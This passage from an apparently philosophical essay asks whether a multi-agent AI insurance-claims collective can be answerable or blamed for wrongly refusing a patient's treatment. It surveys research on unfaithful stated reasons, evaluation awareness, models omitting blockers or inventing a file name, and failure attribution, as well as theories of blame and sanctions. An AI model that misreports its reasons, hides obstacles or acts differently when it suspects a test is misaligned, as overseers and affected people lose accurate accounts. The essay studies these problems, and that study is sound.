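
The tally is also not enough if she next asks why the collective thought she could wait, because the assessors who thought so may have had different grounds. One may have relied on a stable blood test and another on the absence of a specialist's note. "Two of the three assessors thought so" gives the cause of the finding but doesn't justify it. To justify it, the collective would need procedures for agreeing on grounds as well as on conditions. Alternatively, it could let the letter-writing agent report both grounds and admit that nobody had combined them. Human courts face the same problem when judges agree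 on a result for different reasons, and they deal with it by publishing separate opinions.

### Changing the reason and running the decision again

The insurer can check the reason in the letter without relying on any agent's account by changing the fact the letter cites and running the collective again to see whether the decision changes. In this case, its staff would add a record that the cheaper drug had failed and change nothing else in the file. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so staff would run each version many times. If the collective refused the original file 90 times out of 100 and the edited file 10 times, the cheaper drug was an operative reason. If it refused both about 90 times, the letter probably gave the wrong reason.

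*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, formalizes this test for single models. The test changes the factors identified as decisive in a model's written reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically runs similar experiments, also on single models. In one experiment, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short animation script containing a function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled it. The system uses 5 to 15 edits to investigate each puzzling behaviour, which costs about one or two dollars.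 To build clear test questions, the researchers counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15.

An insurer could afford to do this for a disputed refusal, even with five agents instead of one model, but it would have to rerun the assessors and the coordinator. Asking the letter-writing agent whether the decision would have been different tests only how well that agent can guess what the others would have done.

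Removing one reason can give a misleading result if another reason is enough to produce the same decision. The insurer's policy calls for a refusal only if both conditions hold, so removing either one should lead to an approval. If either condition were enough, removing the cheaper treatment would still lead to a refusal, even though that treatment had been one of the reasons for the original refusal. Staff would then have to remove each condition separately and both together.

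Voting can also hide a reason. Suppose that the assessors vote independently, that a cheaper treatment would clearly work, and that each assessor has a 95 per cent chance of judging that the patient can wait. An edit that makes her condition look more urgent cuts this to 80 per cent. This 15-point drop for each assessor lowers the chance of a majority by less than 10 points, from about 99 to 90 per cent. Voting can also exaggerate a reason's effect. If an edit cuts each assessor's chance by 30 points, from 80 to 50 per cent, the chance of a majority falls by about 40 points. Staff should therefore record the individual votes in each rerun as well as the final decision.

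To check whether the letter left anything out, staff would also change facts it doesn't mention, such as the price of the drug. These reruns don't test whether the collective can revise a decision, because each gives it a new file instead of an objection to its old decision. To test revision, staff could keep the file the same and submit both sound and unsound objections. A collective that changed its decision in response to both kinds would be giving in to complaints rather than responding to reasons.

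### How often stated reasons match operative ones

In most experiments on whether AI systems give their real reasons, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's answer changes when they remove it. If it does, the hint affected the answer, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

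Other results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found the accounts of three reasoning models substantially more faithful than those of comparable non-reasoning models, though it tested only hints that push a model towards agreeing with the user. Faithfulness also varies with the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's written reasoning to see whether they carry through to the answer, and links their effect to the difficulty of the task.

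Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared models' stated reasoning with their decisions when information in the prompt conflicted with what they had learned, using 200 factual questions, eight models and four versions of the prompt. Only GPT-4o showed a statistically reliable link between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the widest range of confidence ratings, but across all the prompts its ratings had almost no correlation with its decisions, because the relationship reversed from one version to another. In the models that expose their internal reasoning, that reasoning tracked decisions more closely than the explanations they wrote for users. A letter-writing agent that sees only the assessors' finished explanations may therefore be missing the more informative reasoning.

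Tools that read a model's internal states have not yet solved the problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent the transcript of a model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change that behaviour. Giving the agent any of three such tools did not improve its predictions. One tool describes a model's internal states in plain language, but its descriptions contained an explicit causal claim for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

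Training helped more. Models that practised predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour improved, including on kinds of prompts they had not practised on. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. These results suggest training the letter-writing agent on reruns of the whole collective, so that it learns which changes to a file would have led to approval.

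All of these experiments tested single models. A collective can add further errors, because each agent has only the information the others pass on. Recent evidence about omissions is therefore worrying, though it also comes from single models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but an omission doesn't by itself show an intention to deceive.

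A case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated shows how such an omission can happen. A model invented a file name because its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. The claims assessors could be in the same position if their instructions allow them to return only a yes or a no. An assessor that never saw the test results would vote that the patient can wait, and the coordinator would count the vote. The letter would then report an unsupported finding, even though every agent after the first had passed on its information accurately.

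Newer models may also make the rerun test harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. If an assessor thinks a rerun is a test, it may weigh the file more carefully than it did the first time. Staff can reduce this risk by mixing edited files in with ordinary work, as long as nobody acts on the results for those files.

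### Tracing a refusal to one agent

If the insurer admits that the refusal was a mistake, it will want to know where the mistake came from. Computer scientists call this problem failure attribution. Given the log of a failed task, a method must identify which agent caused the failure and at which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) scores agent and step separately, because an agent may act many times and a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

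Unlike the research on stated reasons, these studies concern groups of agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a dataset of 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o, with each run labelled with its earliest critical error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark of such failures, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The best method they tested identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but Zhu (2026) found in *StepFinder* that they still struggle to identify the root cause in long, repetitive, noisy logs. Zhu's smaller, specialised method was better than these models at finding the step on Who&When, and took 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them.

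Even with better methods, a collective's mistake may not have a single source. In the split vote, suppose a cheaper treatment would have worked, but the patient could not safely wait. Assessors 1 and 3 both voted that she could. Correcting either vote would have produced an approval, so both pass the usual test for a decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a single failure can contain several such errors.

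The choice between them depends on the definition. If the assessors voted in order, assessor 1 made the earliest decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also defines the point at which failure becomes inevitable, when every feasible continuation fails. The refusal reached that point only when assessor 3 voted. Yet assessor 3 doubted that a cheaper treatment would work, and would have approved the request if it had decided alone.

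Now suppose all three assessors wrongly thought the patient could wait. Correcting any one vote would leave a majority for the same conclusion, so no single error was decisive. This is quite likely when the assessors are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes. An engineer should then look for the set of votes that would have to change together to reverse the conclusion. *ASCon* (2026) allows for failures with several faulty agents and steps, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers can extend the standard definition in this way.

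Even a perfect trace would give the patient only a causal explanation. "Assessor 3 misread your file" may be true and may help staff prevent the next mistake, but it doesn't explain what the collective counted as a reason against treating her. A company that blames an error on a junior employee likewise leaves its own reasons unexplained. But the collective could give her the reasons it acted on, and withdraw them, before anyone knew which assessor had made the mistake.

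### Whether language models can answer at all

Keshet (2026) would consider all of this irrelevant. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, he argues that moral responsibility requires an agent with commitments, one that can take an action as its own and later stand by it or disown it. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer reading, by contrast, is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake made by the thermometer.

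Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. They learn statistical patterns in text, then produce each word by sampling from a probability distribution. Sampling can make them give different answers to the same question, but randomness doesn't make a model the author of its answer. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. If he is right, the claims collective's letters can be accurate or inaccurate, but neither the collective nor any of its members can answer for a refusal.

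Part of this argument relies on an outdated description of training. Keshet writes that models learn to predict the next word in human text and that developers sample from them only after this training. But developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and receives rewards for good ones. Predicting human text therefore no longer fully describes what these models learn to do, though this doesn't show that they have commitments.

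The main reply comes from functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a commitment because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. On this view, the collective is committed to a reason if giving that reason shapes what it does next. It would apply the same reason to similar patients, notice when a later letter contradicts an earlier one, and reopen the case when someone refutes the reason. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists usually care about a system's internal organisation too, so Keshet's answer addresses only a weak version of their view.

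The inconsistency about promises is also easier to fix in a collective than in a single model. The insurer could add an agent that compares each new letter with earlier ones and sends conflicts back for another vote. Keshet could say that this only imitates commitment. The functionalist would point out that companies keep their commitments through similar record-keeping and internal checks, and that people hold companies to their word without supposing that they have an inner point of view. Keshet could reply that a company's members do have one. The two sides disagree about whether a group's commitments must ultimately rest on someone to whom they mean something. If they must, an all-AI collective can't make real commitments unless its members have such a point of view, however consistent its letters are.

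*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, people who talk to understand one another implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they are sincere, and they expect to defend these claims if challenged. Monti argues that chatbots can't make such claims in the full sense, because they have no experience of the world, no place in human social life and no inner states to be sincere about. He calls them linguistic machines that perform well in conversation but aren't true participants in it.

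Monti adds that chatbots can't question the norms they operate under and redirect themselves accordingly. For example, they can't contest and revise a developer's ban on certain words. This treats criticising a rule and changing it as one ability. A language model can write a criticism of a rule it has to follow, unless its developers have prevented that too, but it usually lacks the authority to change the rule. A junior clerk may also lack that authority, and the patient can still ask him to justify applying the rule. In the claims case, the insurer's staff control the voting rule and could let the collective amend it after a sound objection. That would meet this part of Monti's complaint as far as outward behaviour goes. His deeper point is that the collective's criticism of its own rules would still lack the experience and self-reflection that make a person's criticism genuine. He allows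 that requiring explanations would at least treat users as people who are owed them.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, draws a different lesson from how conversation works. Assertions and promises normally commit the speaker. A person who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday owes her an apology or an excuse if it is shut. People can hardly make sense of a chatbot's statements without ascribing such commitments to it, although it doesn't seem able to bear them. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people should broaden their concept of responsibility, and he prefers the second. He rejects the idea that a chatbot only speaks on its owner's behalf. That idea is more attractive for a letter on an insurer's headed paper than for a personal assistant that has adapted to one user for a year. His argument shows how natural it is to treat the letter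 as an answer, but people could still be mistaken in doing so.

People, like AI systems, sometimes give reasons that were not their real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which passers-by were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned its position as a reason. Companies do something similar when a board makes a decision and asks the communications department to explain it. If giving the wrong reason were enough to make an agent unanswerable, few people or companies would be answerable for much.

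This comparison only partly defends the collective. Someone who misreports why she chose the stockings usually has many other judgments that guide her actions, and on Smith's theory those make her answerable for most of what she does. Rerunning the claims collective would show whether it has any such judgments about patients. If its refusals responded to how urgently people needed treatment and whether cheaper drugs had failed them, the collective could have given a better answer than an inaccurate letter. But if the refusals depended only on which pages happened to load, then even in an accurate letter the collective could only tell the patient what had gone wrong.

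## Whether an AI collective is a fit target of blame or sanction

Suppose reruns show that the claims collective refused the treatment because it gave the drug's price more weight than the danger to the patient. The patient is angry with the collective, and a regulator is considering a penalty. Shoemaker first tied accountability to sanctions and later to anger, and an AI collective might be a suitable target for one but not the other. A court can order an owner to muzzle a dangerous dog even though nobody thinks the dog did anything morally wrong.

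### Moral agency, knowledge and control

List sets three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. It needs moral agency, the capacity to judge its options as right or wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgments. It needs the information required to assess its options morally, or at least reasonable access to that information. It also needs enough control to choose between the options. Animals are not fit to be held responsible because they lack moral agency. A person may not be fit because others have kept her ignorant.

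Companies can acquire moral agency through how they organise themselves. Many have ethics committees and compliance departments, which allow them to judge that a plan is wrong and act on that judgment. Like Pettit, List thinks outsiders can challenge such a company with moral reasons.

The claims collective has nothing of this kind. Its assessors consider whether a cheaper treatment would work and whether the patient can safely wait, but no agent considers whether refusing her would be wrong. The insurer could add an agent that reads every proposed refusal and sends back the unfair ones, but that agent would need real power over the result. Some of the AI organisations that Shen and colleagues tested made unethical proposals despite having agents that objected, or even compliance plans. An organisation can therefore have something like an ethics committee and a compliance department without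 responding to moral judgments.

Whether the collective had the necessary knowledge depends on how it works. If a page of test results failed to load, the collective didn't know that the patient was in danger. It still had reasonable access to that information if an assessor could have noticed the page was missing and asked for it, but not if the assessors could only answer yes or no.

A fixed voting rule doesn't by itself take away the collective's control, since a person's decisions also follow from her conclusions about the facts. But if the rule requires a refusal whenever both conditions get a majority, the collective can't act on a judgment that a particular refusal is wrong. To meet List's conditions, it would need the power to make exceptions or change the rule.

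List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet all three conditions. Developers could write moral constraints into it. These are easier to verify in advance but very hard to state completely. Or they could train it on examples of good moral decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgment but makes its reliability harder to check. Language models can now discuss the ethics of a refusal at length, but this meets only half of the condition of moral agency, because the discussion must also change what the collective decides.

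Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, would not hold even a collective with all the right capacities responsible. Drawing on Alfred Mele, they argue that autonomy also depends on an agent's history, and that robots lack the autonomy responsibility requires because they are engineered. Like Courtenage's point about designers, this argument counts more against blame than against attributability. JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him, even though it may be unfair to blame him for it.

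But founders design companies too. In *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, Collins and de Haan (2023) describe four organised groups that they consider morally responsible. These groups cause problems for existing theories that make responsibility depend on an agent's history, such as whether it was manipulated. If a company can be responsible despite having been designed, Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why a collective of AI agents can't. They could reply that a company's human members were not engineered.

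### What human members contribute

Storrs-Fox also thinks human members matter, but for a different reason. People may be annoyed with a dog that dirties the carpet, but most don't consider it morally guilty, because dogs can't understand morality. Many philosophers say the same about AI systems, at least now and in the near future. Human members can give a group this understanding, even after AI agents have replaced some of their colleagues. But Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for an action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action. A group of humans and AI agents can do this only if the humans play an appropriate part in producing the action.

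He leaves open which parts are enough. His argument can be applied to a case where the insurer turns the claims collective into a mixed group by giving one person a job in it.

| The person's job | Could her moral grasp affect the refusal? |
|---|---|
| Paying for the computing | No |
| Answering complaints | Only if she can reopen the case |
| Casting one of the three votes | Sometimes |
| Approving each refusal before the letter goes out | Yes, if she has the time and authority to reject it |

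A human who votes with two AI assessors has little influence if they usually agree, because her vote changes the majority only when they disagree. If they are copies of one model and agree on 95 per cent of questions, she decides only the remaining 5 per cent. Having her approve refusals may not give her much influence either. If she has to approve 300 in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each.

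On this account, the all-AI claims collective isn't culpable for the refusal, and many mixed collectives wouldn't be either. Storrs-Fox concludes that there will often be reason to let AI agents act only in mixed groups, so that there is a group others can hold responsible.

The argument depends on the premise that AI members can't grasp moral matters themselves. A referee suggested to List that companies respond to moral reasons only because their human members do. List replied that what matters is whether the company responds, however its organisation achieves this. Suppose an AI agent notices that a refusal endangers a patient, treats the danger as a reason against refusing, and gets the decision changed. List would see no need for a person to be involved too. Storrs-Fox would have to say what a person's grasp of the matter adds, and an obvious answer is that a person can feel the wrong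 as well as identify it.

Hakli and Mäkelä go further than Storrs-Fox and argue that hybrids of people and machines can't be morally responsible. They also hold that if robots can't be moral agents, robots can't bear part of the responsibility for what a hybrid does. Storrs-Fox can accept this claim because he attributes responsibility to the group as a whole. For example, someone can blame an airline for a crash without blaming its autopilot.

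### Whether blame requires feeling

In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins argues that conditions like List's are too easy to meet. Complex machines already have access to evidence and can form judgments about what should be done. Some doubt that machines understand these judgments, but the same doubt applies to groups if their judgments are also just the output of a mechanism. Yet Collins thinks present-day machines are clearly not blameworthy, so she infers that blameworthiness also requires what she calls moral self-awareness. An agent has this if it can be aware, in a way that involves feeling, that "I" have done wrong, am doing wrong or will do wrong.

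Collins supports this condition with an argument by Robert Sparrow, who holds that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. She thinks much the same is true of blame, since one of its main functions is to make its target feel remorse. She also appeals to Shoemaker, who approaches blame through forgiveness. In psychological studies, sincere remorse is the best predictor of forgiveness. Apologies and compensation matter mostly as signs of remorse, and people tend to take back their forgiveness if they learn the remorse was fake. For Shoemaker, remorse is the painful acknowledgment that angry blame demands, and a company can't give it.

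Collins thinks a company can be morally self-aware through its members. A group is morally self-aware if a member feels that the group has done wrong, and has this feeling within her role, because of her role, while performing it and from the group's point of view. Collins gives the example of a university that falls in the international rankings. She might not care about rankings privately, yet feel humiliated as a member of its staff. Her humiliation would reflect the university's concern about rankings rather than her own. Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School starts from a similar premise but concludes that corporations are not blameworthy. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she argues that blame requires guilt, guilt requires feeling, and corporations have no feelings.

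Collins's condition is easier for a mixed collective to meet than Storrs-Fox's. A complaints officer who feels, on the collective's behalf, that it wronged the patient could give it moral self-awareness even if she had no influence on the refusal. Her guilt alone wouldn't make the collective blameworthy, because Collins also requires judgment and control. But if the AI agents supplied those, an insurer could make its collective blameworthy by hiring someone who felt guilty on its behalf. That would be strange, since it is hard to see why her feelings should determine whether the collective deserves blame.

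Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that a group needs no feelings to be a full moral agent. On their account, guilt directs people's attention to the wrong they did, makes them willing to compensate victims and accept criticism, and leads them to change their ways. It has these effects directly, and not only because people calculate that contrition will benefit them. Whatever plays these roles in a company, they argue, is equivalent to guilt for moral purposes.

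They imagine a chemical company, also called Acme, that a competitor accuses of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to adopt the position that the company is responsible. It reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant, donates to environmental causes and begins an expensive cleanup. Its employees may privately think the accusation is false. Acme does all this because its policy is to apologise and pay when it has caused harm, just as other policies lead it to develop profitable products.

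Björnsson and Hess also answer the objection that guilt has to hurt. When an organisation sets out to change its values, the new ones clash with its old habits and commitments. Björnsson and Hess think this conflict can satisfy an indignant victim as well as pain can, because it is disruptive and the organisation is motivated to avoid it. This is the least convincing part of their case. Moving to a new computer system can disrupt a company just as badly, and no victim would find that satisfying. They would reply that the disruption must come from recognising the wrong, but then the recognition seems to be what matters to the victim.

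The claims collective could meet much of their description. After the patient's letter, it might record the refusal as its own mistake, reopen similar cases, and give more weight to danger in future, even though this used up a budget it had other plans for. Staff could test whether it did so only for strategic reasons by checking whether it also reopened the cases of patients who had never complained and whom no regulator was likely to notice.

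Shoemaker doubts that such behaviour could ever be sincere. His example is BP, which operated the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where an explosion in 2010 killed eleven workers and caused a vast oil spill. If BP apologised, he thinks there would be nothing to find out about whether it meant the apology, because BP has no emotions that could make it sincere or insincere. Investigators could find out more about an AI collective by using logs and reruns to check whether its apologies depend on who is watching. This wouldn't reveal a feeling, but Shoemaker concedes that sincerity may matter more than feeling remorse.

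He therefore suggests that a company could become accountable to some extent by installing a commitment device, a response that starts automatically whenever the company does wrong and costs it a good deal in the short term. The claims collective might automatically review its last thousand refusals whenever someone showed that a refusal was wrong. But the insurer would have to install this device and pay for it, so it would be better evidence of the insurer's sincerity than of the collective's.

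### If no member can feel anything

If none of the five agents is sentient, Collins's condition rules out blaming the claims collective, however closely its behaviour resembles guilt. Björnsson and Hess's theory leaves open the possibility of blame, because they argue that if companies can have the equivalent of beliefs and desires, they can also have the equivalent of guilt. They acknowledge that some readers will take this as a reason to reject their functionalist view of moral agency. Rejecting it is more tempting when every member of the collective is an AI. When people blame a company, they can usually imagine someone inside it who feels ashamed, which may make the theory seem more plausible than it is.

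On Collins's account, at least one of the AI members would have to be not only sentient but also able to feel, as part of its role and from the collective's point of view, that the collective had done wrong. An assessor that shuts down after voting never learns what happened to the patient, so it could not feel this about the outcome.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that any blame for the patient's injury can go missing if the collective is not blameworthy. Sometimes nobody is to blame because the harm was an accident. In other cases, somebody is indirectly to blame, as a person may be for what he did while drunk, because he could have stayed sober. The insurer's staff might likewise be to blame for a refusal they never saw if they switched on a collective they should have tested first.

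Veluwenkamp and Hindriks usually treat organisations as moral agents and autonomous machines as minimal agents, which have beliefs and goals but can't respond to moral reasons. One difference is that people operate an organisation by contributing directly to its decisions, while an autonomous machine has only designers, regulators and others who make its work possible. The claims collective has the structure of an organisation, but no person contributes directly to its decisions. If it is only a minimal agent, they would say it has a control gap, because it has the power to harm patients but lacks the moral control that such power calls for. That gap is a reason to make the collective safer rather than to find something to blame.

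### Judging by behaviour alone

The requirements so far concern what goes on inside an agent. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that people don't ask this much of one another. Suppose a man breaks his promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment gives him a reason to keep his promises in future, to avoid being resented again, but that isn't why breaking the promise was wrong. Blame and praise condition people to behave well, whether or not they come to do so for moral reasons, and others usually can't tell what their reasons are.

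Gogoshin concludes that practices of blame and praise test only whether someone can reliably follow moral norms. People acquire this ability partly through their sensitivity to approval and disapproval. A robot could have it by design, without feeling anything, and would then be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community. She leaves others to determine whether engineers can build such a robot.

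Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the ability to follow them, even though others treat them as responsible. On this theory, the claims collective would be responsible for its wrongful refusals if it wrongly refused one request in ten thousand, but not if it wrongly refused nearly all of them. That result is odd, and Piovarchy's view that a stable pattern of wrongful refusals makes a group more blameworthy seems closer to what most people would say.

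Gogoshin also infers too quickly what people care about from what they can observe. A doctor who can observe only symptoms still wants to know about the disease. People accept excuses such as "He didn't know" because they care what was behind an action, even when they have to guess. Gogoshin replies that people mostly ask about motives after somebody has done wrong, and that the answers are unreliable. Unreliability is less of an obstacle with AI collectives, since investigators can examine their records and rerun their decisions.

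Even if Gogoshin is right about responsibility, the patient's anger may not have a suitable target. She adopts Angela Smith's distinction between being responsible and being an appropriate object of active blame, and allows that it might never be appropriate to blame a responsible robot. She acknowledges that robots can't feel guilty or suffer from condemnation, and reports a worry that blaming them would create a "blame vacuum" and turn them into scapegoats.

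### What a sanction could achieve

The regulator can impose a penalty without being angry, but it needs a purpose for doing so. A sanction might give the collective what it deserves, deter it or others from doing the same again, communicate that the refusal was wrong, or incapacitate the collective so that it can't do more harm. Sending a person to prison can serve all four purposes at once. A sanction on an AI collective can serve some of them without serving the others, partly because the insurer can copy the collective.

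| Sanction | Effect on the claims collective | How copying can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Reduces its budget if it controls one; otherwise the insurer pays | The insurer moves the work to a copy with a full budget |
| Retraining | Changes the model that the agents run on | The insurer restores the old version |
| Shutdown | Stops these five agents | The insurer starts five identical ones |
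| Dissolution | Removes the roles and the voting rule, though the agents may work elsewhere | The insurer rebuilds the collective from saved files |

Desert is the hardest purpose for a sanction to serve. If Sparrow is right that punishment requires the possibility of suffering, a collective without feelings cannot be punished. Setting back the collective's goals may not be enough. Opening a window on a cold day sets back a thermostat's goal, for example, but does not punish the thermostat. A setback seems to harm an agent only if things can go better or worse for it, and a collective with goals may still have no interests in this sense.

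Copying also makes it hard to base sanctions on desert. Suppose the insurer runs ten identical claims collectives and one of them refuses the patient. If sanctions depend on desert, only that one should be sanctioned, just as a man doesn't deserve prison for his twin's crime, however alike they are. But the other nine would have refused her too, so a regulator that wants to protect patients has the same reason to stop all ten.

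The lack of interests also makes mistakes less serious. Collins argues that the feelings groups get from their members can give the groups some moral rights of their own. By the same reasoning, a collective with no feelings would have no such rights, so a regulator that shut it down by mistake wouldn't wrong it. The mistake would instead harm others, such as patients who had to wait longer for decisions.

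Deterrence requires the collective to represent the threat and act differently because of it, but not to suffer. A goal can be enough for this. If the collective aims to save money and controls a budget, it has a reason to avoid fines. If it aims to process claims, it has a reason to avoid a shutdown, unless it expects an identical copy to take over, since the shutdown would then hardly affect its goal. A collective that starts each file with no memory of earlier ones can't learn from a past penalty unless someone adds the penalty to its instructions or retrains the model.

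Deterrence can also work without moral understanding. If each wrongful refusal saves 10,000 dollars and the regulator detects one in twenty, a fine of more than 200,000 dollars for each one detected makes such refusals unprofitable on average. A collective that only counted money would respond to this fine as it would to a change in drug prices. If it learned to recognise patients who never complain, it would go on refusing them. Similarly, a penalty for misleading letters might improve the letters without changing the decisions.

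The insurer could test whether threats affect its collective. It would submit the same few hundred files with the usual instructions, then again with an added warning that the regulator will shut the collective down if it wrongly refuses a request. It should also run the files with irrelevant text of the same length in place of the warning, because almost any change in wording can change a language model's output. If wrongful refusals fell, the warning might only have worked as a reminder to be careful. Staff could show deterrence only if the effect grew with the size and likelihood of the penalty. They could test rewards in the same way.

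Communication needs a recipient, but the recipient doesn't have to be the offender. A regulator can use a public penalty to tell the patient that she was right and to warn other insurers. Piovarchy's view of blame as a protest addressed to the moral community fits this purpose well. For the collective to receive the message, it would have to connect the penalty with what was wrong about the refusal and revise its judgments accordingly. Shoemaker allows that companies can respond to protest in this way, because protest demands different conduct rather than an emotion. But if the regulator announced that it had punished the AI collective, the public might wrongly conclude that the insurer was innocent.

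Incapacitation is the easiest purpose to justify, because it doesn't depend on the collective being responsible for anything. A manufacturer can likewise recall cars with worn brakes without holding the cars responsible. The measure works only if it addresses the source of the harm. If the wrongful refusals come from the voting rule, dissolving the collective will stop them, but replacing the agents while keeping the rule will not. If they come from the model, dissolution spreads the problem to wherever the agents work next. The regulator would also have to ban the collective's design, or the insurer could immediately start a copy.

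List suggests sanctions that target a corporation's assets or its operating permissions. The claims collective has only the assets and permissions that the insurer gives it. A fine will usually cost the insurer money, and losing a licence will stop the insurer's business, so both sanctions really fall on the people in charge. They may work very well, but not because the collective is a fit target.

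### Whom people blame

People may keep blaming AI systems whatever philosophers conclude. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared how much people blame a person, a company and a robot for the same action. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed an attention check and didn't rush. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about "Jarvis", who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season followed and many people became seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. Each version had about 43 readers.

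Participants rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7. What Jarvis knew affected the ratings far more than the type of agent he was. For blame, partial eta squared (the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside) was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.038 for type of agent. The type of agent made almost no difference to how wrong the action seemed. People blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee, except when the pollution was harmless and Jarvis didn't know about it.

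They were also just as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer wondered whether people meant this only loosely, so they offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about it. Participants didn't prefer these for the robot any more than for the employee.

Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it did no harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. The evidence for the effect is mixed. The outcome clearly affected blame differently for the three agents, but the fall in the robot's blame was only just significant when it knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

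By contrast, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions, but Stuart and Kneer, who cite this work, could not confirm the result. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covered 36 studies and found that many factors, including humanlike behaviour and cultural context, can lead people to see machines as moral agents. Researchers developed a direct measure of this perception only recently and have rarely used it, so the review also relies on indirect signs such as blame.

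Stuart and Kneer's story featured a single robot, so their results may not apply to AI collectives. They suggest an experiment comparing a human group, a mixed group and a group of AIs. It would show whether the patient's anger at the claims collective is typical.

Experiments on blame don't show whether people's anger is fitting, because they can accurately record a view that is widespread but mistaken. In Champagne's example, a tourist is innocent even though a billion people blame him. The participants also read as fact that the robot knew about the pollution, but philosophers disagree about whether an AI system really has such knowledge and whether it can grasp why the pollution matters.

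The pattern of people's answers is another reason for caution. If the inverse outcome effect is real, people blame a robot less when its action makes others ill. No theory of blameworthiness implies that a robot deserves less blame because its victims had bad luck with the weather. Tok and colleagues also list a machine's appearance and the way researchers present it among the traits that matter. A collective whose letters carry a first name and a friendly face may therefore attract more blame than one that sends plain text, even if both refused the same patient for the same reasons.

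## Whether a collective can be answerable without being open to blame

Suppose the claims collective can give the patient the reasons it acted on when it refused her treatment, but none of its agents can feel remorse or see the refusal from her side. She could then ask the collective to justify itself, but it could never respond to her anger as a person might. The argument that the collective is answerable without being open to blame has six steps.

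1. An agent is answerable for a decision if it made the decision by its own judgment and can give its reasons.
2. An agent is accountable for a decision only if it can have regard for the people affected, or can feel or heed blame.
3. Some AI collectives can judge and give reasons, but can't have regard for anyone and can't feel or heed blame.
4. So some AI collectives can be answerable for a decision without being accountable for it.
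5. An agent is open to blame for a decision only if it is accountable for it.
6. So some AI collectives can be answerable for a decision without being open to blame for it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 has to accept the conclusion. In step 1, judgment and reasons have to be sufficient for answerability. If they were only necessary, a collective could have both and still not be answerable. Step 5 is easy to overlook, because people often treat "not accountable" as if it meant "not to blame". Knudsen and Shoemaker both separate answerability from accountability, as in step 4, but reject step 5.

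### Testing the premises

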